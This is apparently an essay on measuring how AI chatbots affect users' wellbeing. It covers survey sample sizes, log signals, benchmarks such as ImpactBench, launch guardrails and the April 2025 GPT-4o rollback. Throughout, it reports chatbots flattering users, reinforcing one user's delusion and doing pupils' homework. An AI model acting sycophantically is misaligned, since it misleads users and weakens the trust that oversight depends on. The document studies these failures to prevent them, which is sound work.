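|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users | Picks up feelings that leave no trace in the logs | Few people answer, and they may differ from the rest | Users' time |
| Reading behaviour | Covers every user, every day | Harmless causes can produce the same behaviour | Little money, but some loss of privacy |
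| Scoring replies against expert rubrics | Works before launch, without exposing anyone to a bad version | Describes the model's replies, not their effect on the person | Experts' time and computing |

### Asking users

The WHO-5 is a World Health Organization questionnaire with five statements about the past two weeks: that the person felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested and had a daily life full of interesting things. People rate each statement from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The sum of the ratings, multiplied by four, gives a score from 0 to 100, and clinicians often treat 50 or below as a reason to assess the person further. Most of the statements concern mood, though waking up rested is also part of functioning.

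Loneliness needs its own questions, because a cheerful person can still be lonely. A common short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale has three questions, about how often someone lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated.

Many things besides a product affect these scores over two weeks. Answers given right after a session are more closely tied to what the product did. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) proposes asking people after a short chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. It also proposes tracking how they sleep that night. The proposal concerns delusions and suicidal crises, but questions about sleep and the urge to continue would suit almost any product.

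A simple rating is less informative because people tend to rate flattering replies highly, as Cheng and colleagues found. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises the common practice of having people vote for the better of two replies. The votes often follow a very brief exchange and reduce several qualities to one.

Standard scales may not work equally well across cultures. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 132 studies and found that researchers relied on scales developed in the West, with little adaptation to other cultures. A company with users in several countries can therefore compare two versions of its product within each country more reliably than it can compare average scores between countries.

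### How many answers a survey needs

To compare two versions of a product, a company needs roughly this many answers in each arm, the group that gets one of the versions:

answers per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the shift the company wants to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. For a shift of 0.02, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0004 = 39,200 answers per arm. If only 5% of users answer, the company must invite 784,000 users per arm, or almost 1.6 million in total.

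The table assumes that WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is roughly typical.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shift in WHO-5 points | Answers per arm | Users to invite per arm at a 5% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 39,200 | 784,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6,300 | 125,000 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1,600 | 31,000 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 250 | 5,000 |

Only very large companies can collect enough answers to detect the smallest of these shifts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A single experiment would need about that many answers to detect a shift of 0.02.

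A drop in the average as small as 0.4 points can mean that some users feel much worse. The average would fall by that much if one person in ten moved down one step on one of the five statements, but also if 2% of users each lost 20 points and nobody else changed. In a product with a million users, that 2% would be 20,000 people.

Counting people with very low scores doesn't make such harm much easier to find. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 5% of users normally fall below a cut-off. If 2% of users lost 20 points, the share below the cut-off would rise only to about 5.4%, and the company would need about 44,000 answers in each arm of the experiment to detect it.

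Surveying the same people before and after the change helps more. If their two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score roughly halves the number of people needed, but each person has to answer twice.

### Who does not answer

Collecting more survey answers reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. Suppose users who feel fine score 70 and users who feel bad score 40. With the old version of a product, 10% of users feel bad, and with the new version, 20% do. The survey response rate is 6% among users who feel fine and 3% among those who feel bad.

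| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 67.0 | 64.0 | −3.0 |
| Average among people who answer | 68.4 | 66.7 | −1.8 |
| The same, if only 1.5% of people who feel bad answer with the new version | 68.4 | 68.2 | −0.2 |

The survey misses two-fifths of the harm even though people respond to both versions in the same way. If the new version also makes unhappy users less willing to answer, the harm almost disappears from the results. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people decide whether to answer after they have used the product. The response rate falls from 5.7% to 5.1%, which gives some warning.

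A survey inside the app also misses everyone who has stopped using it. One remedy for both problems is to invite far fewer people and try much harder to reach them, with payment, emails and phone calls. If 60% of 4,000 randomly chosen users answer, the company has about 1,200 answers per arm. That is enough to detect a shift of 0.11 standard deviations or more, and missing answers are much less likely to distort the result.

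### Reading behaviour

Logs also cover people who never answer surveys. Morrin and colleagues note that people can be harmed by compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others even if a chatbot never writes anything unsafe. Some of these problems show up in the logs, for example as more sessions after midnight.

Failed attempts to stop are an especially useful measure because the company doesn't have to decide for the user how much is too much. If a pupil sets a limit of 30 minutes and overrides it every evening, she is using the app more than she intended.

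A single sign is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 pupils are losing sleep over the maths app. A rule that flags anyone who practises after 11 pm might catch 14 of them, but also flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49 pupils. Only 14 of the 63 flagged pupils, or 22%, would have the problem. Some of the others may share a tablet with an older sister who uses it late. The rule is more useful for comparing versions of the app, because in a randomised test both groups should contain similar numbers of pupils who share a tablet.

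Logs also record only what users do inside the product. A pupil who closes the maths app at nine and watches videos elsewhere until one will seem well rested to anyone who sees only the app's logs.

Some governments already require companies to respond to such signs. China's rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. According to the newsletter *Regulation and AI Governance* (2026), they require two-hour reminders, pop-ups about overdependence and steps to identify users in extreme emotional states. A company can send the reminders using only a timer, but it has to analyse what users write to identify extreme emotion.

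### Scoring replies against expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging replies. A second language model can apply it, so developers can score thousands of conversations before any user sees the product.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is among the broadest of these tests, with 809 metrics collected from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. A language model drafted the metrics and experts revised them. Another model wrote three scenarios for each metric, and the researchers adapted every scenario for a teenager and an adult. Testing ten chatbots this way produces 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 six-turn conversations.

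A language model simulates the user, with instructions to make the chatbot fail. In one example, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to choose, and presses harder as the enrolment deadline approaches. A judge model then checks whether the chatbot still invited her to weigh her own interests.

The chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst chatbots was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report on the project's website that learning and skill development was the weakest area. There, the chatbots showed the helpful behaviour in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%.

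These results matter for a maths tutor, because one of the harmful behaviours is doing a student's task without teaching her anything. They don't estimate how often ordinary pupils would encounter such behaviour, since the simulated users were trying to cause it.

The judge model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was reported as 0.667. This implies that chance alone would produce agreement in about half the cases, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. The judge and the experts disagreed in about one case in six, so a one-point difference in score isn't a good enough reason to choose one chatbot over another.

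OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, although people also ask chatbots about everyday stress and difficult relationships. MentalHealthBench covers both. It contains 1,215 artificial conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' news brief *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). The experts, from 22 countries, set 5,262 criteria, or about four per conversation. The criteria are weighted so that a missed warning sign can lower a model's score more than a clumsy phrase.

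Chatbots now do well in some of the most serious situations. *K-Bench* (2026) covers suicidality, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, and reports that current models can perform "remarkably well". It also compared its simulated patients with people in real conversations, which few other tests do. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. These findings are consistent with ImpactBench's low scores for learning, because a chatbot can respond well in an emergency and still do a pupil's homework for her.

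HumaneBench tests whether chatbots respect users' attention and independence. *Can AI Be Humane?*, a page by its makers, Building Humane Tech, describes testing 14 models on 800 scenarios and finding that nearly all the models did poorly at respecting attention. Later coverage refers to 15 models. Rumage (2025) reports that most models behaved safely by default. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that many scored higher when instructed to put humane principles first, but only four kept their safeguards under pressure.

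The result matters for the maths company because a model with a good score could become a bad tutor if the company's instructions told it to keep pupils practising. HumaneBench also scores single replies, as one of its makers acknowledges in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*. One suggestion to try another puzzle is harmless, but a test of single replies can't detect a tutor that makes the suggestion 20 times in an evening.

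### Whether good scores predict wellbeing

There is little evidence that people are better off with chatbots that score well. Gong and colleagues, who reviewed the 132 studies, describe the links between automated scores and users' wellbeing as weak. They counted and grouped the studies' methods, so "weak" does not refer to a calculated correlation. They searched the literature in mid-2024, before the 2026 benchmarks existed, and the automated scores they found included how closely a reply matched a reference text. Newer rubrics may predict wellbeing better, but their developers have not yet shown that they do.

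Most of the studies were too small to settle the question. Of the 126 that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants. An experiment with 50 people in each arm can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. The average sample was 533 people, but it would have been about 250 without the largest study, which had 36,070.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues leave the link between ImpactBench scores and users' actual outcomes to future work. To test it, a company could randomly assign users to several chatbots with different scores and compare the users' wellbeing after some months. If users of the higher-scoring chatbots weren't better off, ImpactBench scores would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

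Morrin and colleagues argue that transcripts alone can't show harm, however well a judge scores them. A calm person and an agitated one can write similar words, and psychiatrists know that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Harmful conversations can also run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while many tests stop after five turns. In OpenAI's 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, though the October version was more stable.

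A rubric can reward the wrong response. A chatbot may score a point for refusing to continue a dangerous conversation, but psychotherapy research has linked premature or imposed endings to worse outcomes. Morrin and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove any chatbot's refusals are harmful, and they want researchers to test the effects on people. They argue from clinical experience, published cases and earlier research, and don't estimate how common these harms are.

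Rubrics remain useful for rejecting bad versions before launch. An AI tutor that mocks a child for a wrong answer should fail, whatever the child's state of mind. Once a version passes, developers need to measure children's wellbeing to find out how the tutor affects them.

### Objections to measuring wellbeing

One objection is that a company is being paternalistic when it decides what a good life is. Gloo, a company behind the seven-dimension flourishing test, also publishes a version based on a Christian worldview. The 36 models Gloo evaluated in June 2026 averaged 50 out of 100 on faith and tended to give secular, neutral replies, which an atheist parent might prefer.

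The objection is strong against rubrics that contain disputed values. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that no definitive list of human outcomes is possible. They therefore invite outside experts and communities to propose metrics, and they publish separate results for each area. A parent can then ignore the areas she disagrees with, which she couldn't do with a single total.

The objection is weaker when a company asks users, because a pupil who reports that she wanted to stop earlier has made the judgement herself. A company can also measure wellbeing without imposing a remedy. If pupils lose sleep because they practise late, the app could offer an evening limit that families can turn off. A company that measured only engagement wouldn't be neutral, because it would favour whatever keeps pupils in the app.

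Measuring wellbeing can also be intrusive, because records of sleep, loneliness and distress are more sensitive than records of clicks. Morrin and colleagues want people to donate transcripts that researchers could link to health records, and they recommend informed consent, minimal use of data, separate storage of identifying details and strict limits on access. A product team needs much less data, because it can compare two versions using averages from a random sample of users without recording their names.

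A child's survey answer may suggest she is in danger. If the survey is anonymous, nobody can identify her to help, but she may not answer honestly if her name is attached. The maths company could leave questions about serious distress to school staff, tell pupils who will read their answers, and end the survey with the name of someone they can talk to.

Teams can also game wellbeing scores, which are subject to Goodhart's law like any other target. The maths company could raise its survey results by asking only pupils who had just got a question right. Developers can train models on a public benchmark's prompts, which makes high scores on it less meaningful.

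A company has even more control when it defines good behaviour itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. The replies may well have improved, but the figure only measures how well they meet OpenAI's own standard.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found the leading models statistically tied on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that AI companies cite in their own reports. A buyer therefore can't use the score to choose among those models, though the tie doesn't prove that anyone gamed the test.

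Wellbeing measures are harder to game when the company asks its questions at random times, keeps some test conversations secret and lets an outside organisation run part of the evaluation. It also helps to use different kinds of measure, such as users' ratings and how much they practise after midnight. Asking for ratings when users are happy would raise the ratings but wouldn't reduce the late-night practice.

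### Measures for the maths app

The maths company should give functioning the most weight, because the app is meant to make pupils more capable. Good teaching can be frustrating for a while, so a brief dip in mood isn't necessarily harmful, but losing sleep or confidence is harder to justify.

- **A questionnaire every term.** The main part covers confidence in maths, sleep and free time, the three subjects in the company's goal statement, and gives a score out of 100. The WHO-5 follows as a separate check on mood. Pupils complete both during a lesson, without giving their names, at schools with and without the app. Most pupils in the room will answer, which avoids the low response rate of a survey inside the app. If the standard deviation is 20 points, detecting the 5-point drop that the company has defined as failure takes about 250 unrelated pupils in each group. With whole classes of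 25 and an intraclass correlation (a measure of how alike classmates' answers are) of 0.05, the company needs about 550 pupils, or 23 classes, in each group.
- **Two questions after one session in 20, chosen at random.** "Did you want to stop sooner?" detects unwanted use. "Could you do the next one on your own?" measures confidence, and the company can compare the answer with what happens on the next question.
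- **Two weekly figures from the logs.** These are the share of pupils who practise after 10 pm on school nights and the share of sessions that run past a stopping time the pupil set. The company uses them to compare versions of the app, never to judge individual pupils.
- **A rubric for every new version of the tutor.** Teachers write about 20 criteria, such as leaving the last step to the pupil and letting her go when she wants to stop. The test conversations last 30 turns and include simulated pupils who beg for the answer. ImpactBench's low scores for learning are a good reason to test this before launch.

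The company can leave out life satisfaction, which changes too slowly and for too many other reasons to guide decisions about a maths app. It also doesn't need a loneliness scale as long as pupils use the tutor only for maths, but it should add one if they start confiding in the tutor about their friends and families.

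## Deciding on a launch when the measures disagree

When the maths company has a new tutor ready, it may have a dozen results, and some will conflict. For example, pupils may learn more but sleep less. Someone then has to decide whether to launch, and may be tempted to follow whichever number looks most precise. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented example of such a decision, because OpenAI published an account of it and reporters interviewed many of OpenAI's staff.

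### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such a model. Developers first train it to imitate good replies. The model then writes its own replies, and the training program scores them with several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

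The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also reward agreement. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

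Changing the weight given to user ratings can change which reply a model is trained to prefer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

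OpenAI checked the update in four ways before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some found it slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

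OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's rules for its models discouraged it.

The company then launched despite the testers' unease, because real users had responded well in the A/B test. The testers had only an impression to offer, while the A/B result agreed with the offline scores. That agreement was weak evidence, because neither the A/B test nor the offline evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn, so a good result on that measure was to be expected.

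Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a fuller account in the New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praise the user. Three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy.

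OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The accounts differ, then, on how specific the warning was. If it was vague, OpenAI mainly lacked a test that could have made it precise; otherwise, the company had the information it needed and gave it too little weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

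That previous version, GG, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because the company didn't want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. If the current version already flatters users, a new one that flatters them equally will look harmless in an A/B test. A fallback version therefore has to pass the same tests as a new one.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches when indirect measures or staff judgement pointed to problems in areas such as deception or personality, even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle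 updates.

### Return visits and "healthy engagement"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT. That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions.

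The same post said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. HH, which flattered users, had done well on this kind of measure. Whether users did what they came for would be a better measure, but the post doesn't explain how OpenAI determines that.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent staff a message declaring a "Code Orange" over competition and saying that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described the message to the New York Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

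A growth target is compatible with the August aims, since a more helpful chatbot should also attract more people. The risk comes from setting a figure and a deadline for growth but not for the August aims. A product manager who is 2% short of the target in December can see exactly how much growth a more flattering version would add, but she needs a separate measure of wellbeing, with its own limit, to see how much that version would harm users.

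### A launch procedure

If a team agrees on how it will decide before it has any results, it can reduce the pressure it faces when the measures disagree. The procedure below addresses the points where the GPT-4o decision went wrong.

1. **Choose one primary metric.** It should measure the change that the project is for. With several candidates, a team can launch on whichever one happened to rise.
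2. **Choose a few guardrail metrics and set a margin for each.** The margin is the largest change for the worse that the company will accept. OpenAI had no such limit on sycophancy.
3. **Let a qualitative objection block the launch.** Guardrails cover only the harms that someone thought of in advance. In April 2025, the testers were the only check that picked up the problem.
4. **Release in stages.** A company might give the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a fixed wait at each stage. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users within two days.
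5. **Write a stop rule.** It states which result ends the release, how often someone checks and which version users go back to.
6. **Name an owner.** One person signs the decision and records the reasons, including the reasons for overruling anyone. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the primary metric or on growth.

### How guardrail margins work

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out in full the written rule that the streaming company Spotify uses for deciding on launches. Spotify's system recommends a launch only if at least one success metric is clearly better, every guardrail metric is clearly within its margin, no metric is clearly worse, and the experiment passes validity checks. In one example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are a guardrail so that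 music doesn't grow at the expense of podcasts.

The guardrail test reverses the usual burden of proof, because the team must show that any drop in wellbeing is smaller than a set margin. Suppose the maths company sets a margin of 2 points on its wellbeing questionnaire, which has a standard deviation of 20. It tests a new tutor on 100 unrelated pupils per version, and the average score falls by 1 point, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.7 to +3.7. This result doesn't prove harm, but the tutor still fails the guardrail because the true drop could easily be more than 2 points. A test this small is unlikely to pass, so teams have no incentive to run one.

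With 5,000 pupils per version, the same 1-point fall has an interval from −1.7 to −0.3. The new tutor is within the margin but clearly worse than the old one, so it still wouldn't qualify for launch under Spotify's rule. Requiring no clear decline becomes very strict in large tests, which can detect trivial declines. A company could reasonably have the owner decide such cases instead, as long as it decides on this beforehand.

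More guardrails make it harder to launch even a harmless change. If a test has an 80% chance of clearing each guardrail when nothing has got worse, and the metrics are independent, its chance of clearing ten is only 11% (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues propose dividing the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With three guardrails and a total risk of 20%, each test gets a risk of 5%, which requires about 75% more users than a 20% risk. The standard of proof for each guardrail can stay the same, because a bad change has to pass all of them to launch.

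Declines within the margin can also add up over several launches. Five launches that each lower the questionnaire score by 1.5 points would all be within a 2-point margin, but together they would lower it by 7.5 points. The company can detect this by comparing its pupils once a year with pupils at schools that don't use the app.

### Why small tests miss rare harm

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, and the rates don't show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused, since some people turn to it because they are already unwell.

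To find out whether a new version makes such cases more common, a company needs roughly this many people in each arm of an A/B test:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ is the new one, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 0.15% to 0.18%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.003295 ÷ 0.00000009, or about 287,000. The last column of the table is based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

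| Old weekly rate | New weekly rate | People needed per arm | Extra people affected per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,600 | 1.2 million |
| 0.07% | 0.084% | 616,000 | 112,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.14% | 33,600 | 560,000 |

With 10,000 people per arm, the company would expect 15 cases with the old version and 18 with the new one. It would have about an 8% chance of detecting that difference, so failing to detect one would be almost no evidence that the new version causes no more cases than the old one.

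The formula gives too small a sample because it assumes that the company can recognise every case. Suppose its software finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The measured rates are then about 0.22% and 0.24%, and the company needs about 630,000 people per arm.

A very large company can use the first stage of a release as its test. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 1% of them would have been 5 million people, far more than the table requires. The company still has to wait long enough for the harm to appear, and someone may take more than a week to become attached to a chatbot.

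Companies can also test difficult cases instead of waiting for them to occur. OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide rated 91% of the October 2025 model's replies as acceptable. A company could detect a drop from 91% to 88% with about 1,600 test conversations per version, without putting any user at risk. Like other tests of replies, this one can't replace monitoring after launch.

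### Are vetoes too subjective and too slow?

A product team might object that blocking a launch because of one reviewer's feeling gives that person's taste too much power. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health were desirable. If professionals with shared guidelines differ this often, a single reviewer will sometimes block a good product.

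The number of objections needed to block a launch makes a large difference. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 20% of good versions and 60% of bad ones. If one objection is enough, they block 94% of the bad versions but also 49% of the good ones. If two are needed, they block 65% of the bad versions and only 10% of the good ones. A sensible compromise is for one objection to trigger a specific test and for two to block the launch until the team has dealt with the problem.

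Deciding by metrics also requires judgement. Someone at OpenAI chose how much the thumbs-up signal should count, and someone has to choose every metric and margin. Those choices come earlier and are less visible than a tester's objection the week before a launch.

Delaying a launch harms users when the new version is better. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them less prepared to use it, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't measure how much they gain, but the general argument is sound. If a better tutor would help 1,000 pupils to learn fractions this term, a needless month of delay harms them.

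A time limit can keep the delay short. The objector writes down what she saw, attaches a few conversations and states what result would change her mind. The team then has five working days to test the concern, and it doesn't launch until it has done so. In the GPT-4o case, a suitable kind of test already existed, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A few days' delay would have been much less disruptive than a public rollback.

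Vetoes are least useful when nobody dares to use them or when managers always overrule them. The owner should therefore record every objection, the decision and what happened afterwards. After 20 launches, the company can check whether the objectors tended to be right.

### Monitoring after launch

Some harms become visible only when large numbers of people use a product in their own way. In spring 2025, OpenAI was searching its users' conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how often ChatGPT was the cause, but they include the kind of harm a small A/B test would miss.

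For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but a detector is useful only if its flags lead to some action.

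OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. It has also described a plan to fully automate detection, in which only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, may reach a small team of human reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages.

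Suppose a service has a billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them are at risk. If a detector finds 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 11.3 million flags a week, of which 12% are correct. If each reviewer checks 1,000 flags a week, checking them all would take more than 11,000 reviewers. A stricter detector would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people at risk.

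OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default model in August 2025. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company also checked that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, which amounts to a guardrail on everyday quality.

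#### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a version for users aged 13 to 17. It has a Study Mode that guides pupils through a problem, reminders for pupils who try to have it do their homework, and suggestions to take breaks. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI also began publishing results of tests designed for under-18s.

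Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, ran the same tests before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media stood by its findings because some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that.

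The homework results are especially relevant to the maths company. In 80 tests with Study Mode off, the new reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT did the whole assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. A company that only counted how often the reminder appeared would have judged it a success.

Other results were mixed. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. In one conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. A company should leave people in crisis out of its A/B tests, for their sake and because their votes are a poor guide to what helps them.

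The tests before and after the launch were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area, and the testers were adults following scripts. The tests are better evidence that the protections can fail than of how often they fail for real teenagers.

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents who trusted the announcement would expect alerts, less friend-like behaviour and better help with learning. He said the new version acted much like the old one on all three. Even working controls may reach few families. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that most families get no help from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them. OpenAI has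 since published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

#### Sycophancy in personal advice

Sycophancy is common enough to measure in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or giving way under pressure. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

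Anthropic then built practice scenarios from the ways people push back and used them in training. In a test that started from real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement. The grader was a version of Claude, and the researchers couldn't see what people did with the advice.

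Once a company has measured the rate of sycophancy, it can set a guardrail for it. Detecting a rise from 9% to 10% takes about 13,500 advice conversations per version, far fewer than the rare harms require. Relationship advice needs its own guardrail because it made up only 12% of the advice conversations. If sycophancy on that topic rose from 25% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points.

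### A conflicting result in the maths app

Suppose the maths company tests a livelier version of its tutor for one term, with 80 classes of 25 pupils on each version. It set the limits in September. The results below are invented, and the 90% confidence intervals take into account that classmates tend to get similar results.

| Measure | Role | Limit set in September | Change with the new tutor | Outcome |
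|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who solve a new fraction problem unaided | Primary metric | Clear rise | +5 points (1.1 to 8.9) | Pass |
| Questionnaire on confidence, sleep and free time, out of 100 | Guardrail | At most 2 points lower | −1.2 points (−2.7 to +0.3) | Not shown to be safe |
| Pupils who practise after 10 pm on school nights | Guardrail | At most 2 points higher | +3 points (0.7 to 5.3), from 8% to 11% | Fail |
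| Three teachers' reading of 200 conversations | Can block | Fewer than two objections | Two objections | Block |
| Practice days per week | For information | None | +0.4 days | No vote |
| Pupils' rating of the tutor | For information | None | 9% higher | No vote |

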